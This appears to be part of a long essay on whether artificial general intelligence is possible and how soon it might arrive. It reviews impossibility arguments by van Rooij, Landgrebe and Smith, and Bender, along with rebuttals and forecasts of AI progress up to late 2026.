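Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the first of the four steps contains a mistake. Ingenia's method has to work on human behavior, but the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any source that a computer could imitate. A method might learn human behavior well but fail on other sources, so those failures would not show that it can't learn human behavior. The proof works only if M can learn from every such source, which is far more than an AGI would need. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no method can learn from all of them.

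Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would rule out things computers already do. If "human behavior" is replaced by "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", every step still holds, and the proof concludes that no network can feasibly learn to label the photographs, even though networks learned to do so in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than average, which a beginner could program.

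Human behavior is much more orderly than an arbitrary puzzle. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A learning method does well when its built-in tendencies, called inductive biases, suit the order in the data. The networks that learned ImageNet look for the same small patterns in every part of an image, which works well because a dog looks much the same on the left of a photograph as on the right.

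The proof's defenders could reply that it covers only data sources that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction still allows the output of cryptographic hash functions, which programmers design to look like noise, and nobody has shown that human behavior resembles such output. Defenders could also reply that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so some human behavior must be as hard to predict as the hardest puzzle. But if the data include what people write down along the way, learning may become much easier. Learning is impossible if the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key that a spy uses to encrypt a message, but nobody expects an AGI to guess that key.

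Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like behavior can be learned. A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of how people behave, which nobody has. Van Rooij and Guest stand by their conclusion and repeated in a 2026 article that AI systems are decoys.

Another problem for the theorem is that chatbots seem to have met its low standard. There are about 4 × 10^28 ways to fill 20 characters with letters and spaces, and nearly all are gibberish. A random reply to "How are you?" would almost never be something a person might say, whereas a chatbot's reply usually is. Chatbots also give sensible answers about documents hundreds of pages long. Van Rooij and colleagues say existing systems fail to meet even this standard. They could argue that the difficulty appears only as situations get longer without limit, so success at any particular length proves nothing. But the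 situations people face are limited in length, and a theorem that doesn't rule out success at those lengths doesn't rule out AGI.

Children are a further difficulty because they learn to behave like people from far fewer examples than Ingenia has. Whatever a newborn's brain does is therefore a feasible method for learning human behavior. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce that brain and that engineers have no quick way to find an equivalent. That may be true, but their theorem is about learning from samples, not about how hard it is to find a good starting point.

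The theorem is also about behaving like a person, while OpenAI's charter and several other definitions of AGI concern only what a system can do. A model that trains on its own proofs that pass a check learns from them whether or not a person would have written them. Such a model could become better than people at most jobs while behaving less and less like them.

### What makes a system “complex”?

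Landgrebe and Smith make a broader claim. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* came out in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, as *In Our Own Image* (2024) notes. They published a second edition in 2025 and defended the argument again in an October 2026 paper.

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish "logic systems", whose behavior people can capture in equations, from complex systems, whose behavior they can't. A nuclear reactor in normal operation is a logic system. The weather and the stock market are complex systems, and so are the brain and most of its surroundings. Simon (2023), a philosopher at the University of Montreal who reviewed the book, lists the seven features they attribute to complex systems. The parts and boundaries of these systems change over time. Different parts play different roles, several physical forces act at once, and a supply of energy keeps the system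 from settling down. The system's relation to its surroundings also keeps changing, small differences at the start can have large effects later, and the system is non-ergodic.

Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can construct a good enough model of a complex system such as the brain, so no computer, however fast, can do what a brain does. They accept that partial models exist, and count language models, whose grammar is mostly correct, as an example.

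### A gamble that ruins the average player

A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once:

lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the average of a quantity X over one long history, and the right side is its average over all possible histories. Rolling a die is ergodic. One person who rolls it 6,000 times will average about 3.5, and so will 6,000 people who roll once each.

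Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. A player starts with $100 and repeatedly tosses a coin. Heads multiplies the money by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. After one toss, half of all players have $150 and half have $60, an average of $105, so the average grows by 5% per round. But someone who keeps playing will get heads about half the time, and one head and one tail turn $100 into 100 × 1.5 × 0.6 = $90, a loss of about 5% per round. After 100 rounds, the average over all possible outcomes is about $13,150, while the typical player has 52 cents. Only about 14% of players finish with more than they started with, and a very lucky few account for most of the average.

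So an average over many people can be a poor guide to what will happen to one of them. Landgrebe and Smith see a similar problem in machine learning. Developers measure a model's average error on past examples. According to statistical theory, that error will stay about the same only if new examples come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of cases with the same patterns. A model that predicts the number of passengers on a bus route from ten years of records may be very accurate until a railway opens along the route. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is always like this, so a model's success on past data can't guarantee that it will cope with the future.

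They are right that there is no guarantee, but that doesn't mean the model will fail. The gamble shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy to model. Its behavior follows from two multipliers and a fair coin, and a program could infer these from a short record of play. Landgrebe and Smith grant that the example is simpler than a real complex system, which has no such regular pattern. On that account, the lack of lasting patterns makes prediction impossible, and non-ergodicity alone is not enough.

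Human life has many lasting patterns. For example, people dislike long journeys both before and after a railway opens, so a forecaster who knows why they take the bus can make a reasonable guess about how many will switch to the train. Experiments like those with the taxi networks can test whether a machine can learn patterns of this kind, or only figures such as the number of passengers on a Tuesday.

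### Can a big enough network represent anything?

Some people answer Landgrebe and Smith with the universal approximation theorem, which several mathematicians proved in 1989. Take any continuous function f over a bounded range of inputs, and choose any tolerance ε, however small. Then there is a neural network with a single hidden layer whose output g(x) satisfies

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε

for every input x in the range. If intelligent behavior is a function from what someone perceives to what they do, some network must come as close to it as anyone likes.

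Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem shows only that such a network exists, not that training would ever find it. This is a good reply, because proving that something exists doesn't necessarily provide a way to find it.

They also point out that the theorem assumes a fixed function and a bounded range of inputs, whereas real situations keep changing and have no clear limits. This is less of a problem than it seems, because the circumstances can be part of the input. The right answer to "Is it raining in Oslo?" changes from day to day, but attaching a current radar image to the question fixes the answer. A chatbot with web search can get such information. But nobody can supply every circumstance that might matter, so some of the difficulty remains.

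The universal approximation theorem therefore doesn't prove that AGI is achievable. But that alone doesn't establish Landgrebe and Smith's claim that AGI is impossible.

### Does physics settle the question?

Another argument that AGI is possible starts from physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. An ordinary computer can't do this exactly. The argument is that a brain is a finite physical system, so a computer could simulate one, and the simulation would behave as intelligently as the original.

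Landgrebe and Smith raise three objections. First, Deutsch's principle is an unproven conjecture. Second, simulating a brain would require the right equations and the starting state of both its roughly 10^26 particles and the surroundings with which it constantly exchanges energy and information, and nobody can measure that state. Third, even a perfect simulation would follow only one possible history, so it couldn't predict an open environment.

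The second objection is strong against any plan to copy a brain particle by particle. The third is weak, because a person also lives through only one history and can't predict an open environment. A perfect simulation of a good accountant would do the accounts as well as the accountant.

In making the second objection, Landgrebe and Smith say that they do not claim a complex system would be uncomputable if people knew its equations and starting state. They call themselves materialists and deny that intelligence involves anything non-physical. So they use "impossible" to mean that people will never obtain the necessary models. Like van Rooij and colleagues, they leave open the possibility that a program with human intelligence exists, but argue that nobody could find it.

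Bender questions whether intelligence is computable at all, but she offers no proof that it isn't. She traces a history of scientists comparing the nervous system with the technology of their day, including hydraulic machinery, pianos and telephone wiring, and suggests that “the brain is a computer” is one more such metaphor. That history is a reason to be cautious about calling the brain a computer, but a machine might match human abilities without working like a brain. She also draws on van Rooij and colleagues' criticism of “makeism”, their word for the belief that people can rebuild the mind as a program and thereby understand it. But their theorem can't support her doubt about computability, because it assumes that human thought is computation.

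### Must a machine reproduce a brain?

Landgrebe and Smith write in their book that human-level intelligence can be engineered only by emulating the human “neurocognitive system” in software. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes emulation from simulation. One machine simulates another if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, by whatever method. It emulates the other if it also follows the same procedure. A calculator and a schoolchild both find that 56 × 7 is 392, but the calculator doesn't use memorized times tables. Rapaport thinks that AGI requires only simulation, and he quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: “We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly.” He also thinks that AGI has to fall within the range of human ability, not match any particular person.

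Simon points out that no model can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach the coast, but models can simulate hurricanes that behave like real ones. Similarly, if brains are as complex as Landgrebe and Smith say, it may be impossible to make an exact digital copy of a particular person. A new system with human-level intelligence could still be possible, because it need not be as complex as a human.

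Rapaport also objects that Landgrebe and Smith move from “nobody knows how to model this” to “nobody ever could”. They compare their result with Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing showed that such a program would lead to a contradiction, but Landgrebe and Smith have no such proof. They argue instead that AGI would take a mathematical revolution greater than the invention of calculus, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as authorities who thought such a revolution impossible. Rapaport replies that prehistoric hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either.

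Rapaport thinks that language models only appear to understand, and that AGI would need to combine them with other methods, such as explicit reasoning about common sense.

Landgrebe and Smith have replied that their argument never required a perfect copy of the mind. They say people can't model any complex system well enough, even the one that lets a foraging parrot handle a new situation. But developers built chatbots without first modeling how people use language. They trained a network on text and tested its output. They still can't predict its answers in detail, which is a serious safety concern but didn't prevent them from building it.

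### Do people manage any better?

If past experience is a poor guide to a changing world, it should be a poor guide for people too. Simon asks whether people really cope with hurricanes and stock-market crashes. They don't if coping requires a complete and accurate model, but they do if it means getting by with rough and often mistaken ones. Computers can already do some of that, since computer models are among the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes. Either way, how people cope gives no reason to think that a machine would need a complete model.

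Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond well to such a world without any preparation, which is what they mean by intelligence. But they also hold that the brain is purely physical, so some physical system already acts sensibly without a complete model of the world. They argue that an artificial system couldn't do the same because people can't write down the mathematics of how the brain does it, but evolution produced the brain without anyone writing that mathematics down.

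They sometimes demand more of machines than of people. They say that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, which is unattainable in traffic. As Rapaport points out, no human driver is that reliable, and the sensible comparison is how many serious accidents human drivers and self-driving cars have.

Simon also doubts that computers lack the seven features. A network's parameters keep changing during training, they can get stuck in one region of possible settings, and a tiny change may lead to a different result. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a program can produce output resembling that of a complex system without being one. But the output is what matters for doing a job.

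### Have the predicted failures happened?

An argument that AGI is impossible should at least predict what machines will fail to do. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that it is mathematically impossible for a machine to master human dialogue in its full generality. They said that machine learning had succeeded at translation but could not be extended to dialogue, except in “highly restricted contexts”.

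ChatGPT appeared three years later. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the results of a five-minute Turing test. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time, when both models were instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. Llama's rate was not significantly different from that of the real people. Judges picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o 21% of the time.

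A five-minute typed conversation covers much less than the full range of human dialogue, which includes marriages and peace negotiations. But the judge can raise any topic, which is hardly a highly restricted context, so the prediction has done badly. Landgrebe and Smith maintain that ChatGPT changed nothing, because a chatbot only computes a likely continuation and doesn't know anything. They have also said that nobody could engineer a machine to answer a heckler with a witty riposte. An audience could test that claim by comparing a chatbot's replies to heckles with a comedian's.

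Their October 2026 paper contains a newer prediction, that machines will be unable to cope with token sequences absent from their training material. Taken literally, this was false when they wrote it, because there are so many possible strings of words that almost every long chatbot reply is a new sequence. Six weeks later, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which runs to 17 million lines, and nobody can have written most of them before.

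Landgrebe and Smith probably mean new kinds of situations, not merely new strings. GPT-6 Astra's success at the private ARC-AGI-3 games is evidence against that version of their claim too, though weaker, because outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data. Landgrebe and Smith cite Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking", but some of the failures it reported came from faults in the test.

They accept that flawed benchmarks don't prove their thesis, and successes short of AGI don't refute it. But the difficulty they describe is real. The taxi network trained on shortest routes handled detours poorly, while the one trained on random wandering handled them much better. If models of this kind were bound to fail whenever circumstances changed, changing the training data should not have helped so much.

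## How soon do forecasters expect AGI, and how good is their record?

Critics who doubt that AGI is near often cite a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. By November 2026, several prominent forecasters expected something like AGI within one to three years. The researchers and the forecasters could both be right, since AGI could arrive that soon through some other method.

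### Who the 76% were

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a large scientific society, ran the survey for a report published in March 2025. It asked how likely “scaling up current AI approaches” was to yield AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly at universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. They were volunteers, not a random sample of the field.

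Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, but only 36% answered those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% figure is based on answers from roughly 170 to 260 people. News reports such as TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* attributed it to all 475.

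The original question was also vaguer than TechSpot's description of it, which refers to adding computing power and data to current models. AAAI prepared its report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when training models to reason step by step was still new. Some respondents may have counted that training as a current approach, while others may have considered only more pretraining. The question also gave no date, so someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect a new method to produce AGI by 2028.

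*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 77% of the respondents put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. About 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. University researchers can rarely afford the largest training runs, so they gain if other methods turn out to matter, much as companies gain from the belief that they won't.

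### Does AGI need another method?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the best-known researcher to argue that language models will not lead to human-level AI. One of LeCun's arguments concerns errors. Suppose each token has a chance e of sending an answer off course, and nothing can bring it back. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability

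(1 − e)^n

If e is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer stays correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never does.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that a model can't recover from an error. Models trained to reason step by step often backtrack after a mistake, and agents can run their code to check whether it works. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem wrote about 13 million tokens each. If every token had carried a one-in-a-million risk of a permanent error, an agent would have had only about a two-in-a-million chance of writing that many without one.

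LeCun also argues that text contains too little of what people learn from living in the world, since a small child takes in far more data by eye than anyone could read. His 2022 paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" proposes systems that learn from video by predicting an abstract summary of what happens next, instead of every pixel, and use those predictions to plan. His argument about the limits of text has held up better, since robots remain much less capable than chatbots even though leading models now train on images as well as text.

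People who run AI laboratories have made similar lists of what is missing. In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind named hierarchical planning, long-term memory and a system's ability to invent its own hypotheses. He also thinks an AGI should be consistent, whereas current models are strong at some things and surprisingly weak at others. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who contributed to the AAAI report, has criticized the vast investment in scaling, according to TechSpot.

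The usual reply is that the present approach keeps changing. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, revisits a March 2025 article that named four sources of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, letting a model reason for longer before it answers, and the software that turns a model into an agent. Todd expected all four to keep working through 2028, and so far they have. Only pretraining is text prediction in the original sense, and chatbots now also use tools and saved notes. When a chatbot sends a proof to Lean, a learned network works with a symbolic program, which is roughly what many of the AAAI respondents thought necessary.

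Critics who said that predicting text would not be enough can point out that developers had to add other things, while their opponents can reply that developers added them to the same kind of network and never had to replace it. It is unclear whether further additions will close the remaining gaps, such as the lack of lasting memory, in the next few years.

Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, in a November 2026 essay summarized by the Russian technology site iXBT, says that researchers have not agreed on this. Genewein lists continual learning, modeling the world, decision-making and forming truly new concepts as unsolved, and adds that scaling faces a shortage of good data, diminishing returns and physical limits on building data centers. But by Genewein's figures, effective computing power for AI has grown at least tenfold a year for a decade. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much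 computing, training algorithms become three to six times as efficient, and investment supplies the rest. If that continues, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today might need $1,000 worth in ten years. A method that uses far too much computing to be practical now could then be affordable, though cheaper computing won't help if the method is missing something.

### Turning a trend into a date

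Most forecasts that AGI will arrive soon extend a trend to some threshold. The choice of threshold can matter as much as the trend. For example, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours in early 2026. If horizons grow tenfold a year, they will reach a month of work in spring 2027 and ten years of work in spring 2029. If they double every seven months, as they did earlier, they will reach those thresholds in 2028 and 2032. Nobody knows what length of task, if any, a model would have to complete to replace a programmer.

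The AI Futures Project, a small research group, ran into this problem with its own model. The group is known for "AI 2027", a scenario of April 2025 in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call the reliance on time horizons a huge weakness and prefer to use coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. They estimate how long the quantity

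uplift − 1

takes to double, then extend the curve to the level they expect when a company could do without human programmers. To take invented numbers, if uplift is 1.5 today and the part above 1 doubles every six months, uplift will be 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after eighteen months. They subtract 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference.

On November 5, 2026, METR published a report on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. It gave forecasters an estimate of the whole company's progress rather than its programmers' productivity. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times,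 and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The concern is that better AI could speed up research and so produce still better AI sooner, in a feedback loop. But even without that loop, METR's range implies very different dates. If AGI were two years away at the old pace, it would be about 18 months away at 1.3 times that pace, 12 months at twice the pace and eight months at three times.

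Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. Anthropic redacted the most important data, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish said were proprietary and could help competitors. McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was “hard to say exactly how much” AI was speeding up research. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the result and says the case depends on models Anthropic has not released. From the public models alone, a reader could conclude that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the same rate. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration, which a forecaster would particularly want to see.

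### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days later, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

They then used several methods to date the arrival of what they call a Superhuman AI Researcher. A straight-line projection of models' “research taste”, roughly their judgment about which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's chart of how much of its research it had automated gave late 2027, and staff members' estimates of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7 figure, gave February 2027.

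Most of these results depend on Anthropic's measurements or its staff's reports, so the methods are less independent than they look. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates will be too early for the same reason. Naam used data from OpenAI and Google instead, and found that the length of task OpenAI's staff could reliably hand over to AI had grown much more slowly between June and October than such forecasts implied.

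Other forecasters used different standards. On November 25, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot". The Free Press Journal's "'It's Soon'" reported in October that Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thought the AI Futures Project was somewhat too confident.

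| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would sooner rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | The same | In 2027, a little under 50% |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028, 35–65% |
| Legg | Minimal AGI: can do the cognitive things that people typically can | Before 2028, 65% |
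| Hassabis | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Its first milestone is narrower than AGI, because a system could do excellent AI research and still be unable to follow a film. Its other milestone, matching the best expert in every field, is harder to reach than AGI under most definitions, which require only the ability of an ordinary or well-educated adult.

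Legg's minimal AGI is close to the everyday meaning of the term. In an earlier interview, reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, he proposed testing for it with a large set of typical human tasks. If a system passed them all, teams of people would spend months looking for something ordinary that it couldn't do. He expected full AGI, which could also devise new scientific theories or compose symphonies, three to six years after minimal AGI.

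Hassabis uses a standard more like Legg's full AGI. One test he has proposed is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, Legg's earlier estimate would put full AGI between 2030 and 2033. Hassabis is therefore the more optimistic of the two, even though his date is later.

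The AI Futures Project has also revised its forecasts a lot in a short time. Its AI 2027 scenario had AI taking over its own development in 2027. At the end of 2025 the group pushed its dates back, and its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said “around 2030”, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's middle estimate for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Another update followed in November. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, and the group publishes its reasons. But a date that moves by years within twelve months could easily move again, which makes “2027” an estimate rather than a measurement.

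### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened and concluded that nearly everybody had underestimated AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, did worst. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

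| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task completed 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
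| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. AAAI surveyed its members, who do similar work, at around the same time. The forecasters' error of nearly 30 years is a reason not to treat a majority of AI researchers as an authority on how far present methods can go, though it doesn't show that the 76% in the AAAI survey are wrong about scaling.

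Todd is not a neutral scorer. In the March 2025 article, Todd argued that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and many readers accused Todd of believing company hype. Todd also chose which forecasts to include, but the scorecard does include Todd's own mistakes. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous mathematics problem by the end of 2027. A forecast that revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

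Todd gives two reasons for having underestimated the pace of progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old rate and the new one. Todd also misread early scores. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% in six months and expects two more points every six months will badly underestimate later scores.

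Most of these questions concern benchmarks and sales, which don't measure AGI. Todd and others correctly forecast that AI would have little effect on jobs and economic growth by now. Hanania similarly writes in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who expected AI to improve very fast were right, but that it has not yet transformed daily life as some expected.

### Sceptics and enthusiasts by the same standard

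Sceptics have done badly at naming things AI could not do. Bender and Koller thought that no pure language model could complete “three plus five equals”, and Landgrebe and Smith expected machines to hold conversations only in very restricted settings. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of mathematical progress that AI has since made. Marcus called the forecast “pure fantasy”, but AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem 14 months later.

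Marcus also called AI 2027 “pure science fiction mumbo jumbo”, as The Independent reported. It is too early to know whether he is right. The superintelligence in the scenario has not arrived, but by the AI Futures Project's own estimate in August, events had moved at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. AI 2027 's revenue forecast was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was around $65 billion.

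Some sceptics have avoided specific claims, so their record is hard to score. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, of doubting at every stage since 2019 that AI would get much more intelligent than it already was. Pinker himself argues that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. That could be true of a system far more capable than any person, so it isn't a prediction that can be checked.

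Enthusiasts have mostly been wrong about dates. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five well-known predictions, marking four as missed and one as correct. The correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

- Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
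- Sam Altman expected agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90% of code that year.

The site picks the most attention-grabbing claims, which are likely to be the least careful, and it counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss. Musk's and Hinton's predictions were wrong in substance, whereas Altman's and Amodei's seem to have been roughly right about what would happen but wrong about when.

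Kokotajlo has the best record of the enthusiasts. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he wrote a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026. Alexander (2025) writes in *Introducing AI 2027* that it reads like a slightly garbled history of events up to early 2025. The account dated American restrictions on chip exports to China to 2024, two years late, was three years late on AI winning at the board game Diplomacy, and predicted a flood of AI propaganda that didn't appear. Alexander helped to write AI 2027, so this is a friend's assessment, but the 2021 text is public, so anyone can check it.

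This record gives little reason to trust sceptics who claim that AI won't do some well-defined task within a few years, or enthusiasts who give a date for a change in society. Forecasting AGI involves both kinds of claim. Passing Legg's tests would partly require doing well-defined tasks, on which progress has beaten most forecasts. But hostile testers searching for failures for months would also find messy work, on which progress has been slower. We can't tell from past forecasts about benchmarks which kind of work will matter more.

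### Will institutions set the pace?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-developed argument for expecting fast AI progress to have slow effects. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a new species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change.

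Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two groups. One, which includes many AI company leaders, expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. The other treats existing professions and rules as fixed and wants technology to fit around them. In medicine, for example, the first group expects AI to cure nearly all diseases soon. The second points out that the slow part is clinical trials, which take years, rather than drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but ask how to make trials faster, perhaps by doing some of the testing in computer simulations and reforming the agencies that approve drugs.

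This forecast is about hospitals and offices, so it could be right even if Legg's minimal AGI arrives next year. It is a weaker objection to the AI Futures Project's forecast, which is about research inside an AI company. Anthropic doesn't need a regulator's approval to change how it runs experiments, and its staff can start using a new model the day they finish training it.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a “growing chasm” between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor's team takes seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research, and plans to repeat the test with newer models.

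METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic by scores on well-specified tests, which their argument counts as the easy kind of work. If the hard part of AI research is deciding what to try, models could improve twice as fast on such tests while the discovery of new methods sped up much less. Epoch's trial gives this some support, since the models in it tended to reuse existing ideas. But developers have already made a lot of progress by running huge numbers of small experiments with measurable results, which agents are well suited to. The 2027 forecasts depend on how much of the remaining progress can come from such experiments.

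### Why Bender offers no date

Bender argues against AGI without saying when, if ever, it might arrive. This follows from her objections to the concept. In her view, "artificial intelligence" names no single technology, so there is no single thing whose progress can be measured, and intelligence may not be computable, so AGI may be impossible.

Bender adds that fiction makes such forecasts seem more believable than they should. Audiences already know thinking machines from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* and Isaac Asimov's stories, and scientists who talk earnestly about AGI draw on that familiarity. AI 2027 is open to this criticism because it presents its forecast as a story with spies and an arms race. Readers tend to find a detailed story more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely.

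Her position is consistent, but it means no rate of progress would lead her to expect AGI sooner. It is also a weak answer to a forecast that defines its milestone. The AI Futures Project, for example, defines a Superhuman AI Researcher by which of two research teams a company would prefer.

Bender could reply that a company's preference is poor evidence, since managers sometimes replace people with software that does the job worse. Forecasters could address that objection by having judges from outside the company compare the quality of the two teams' research.
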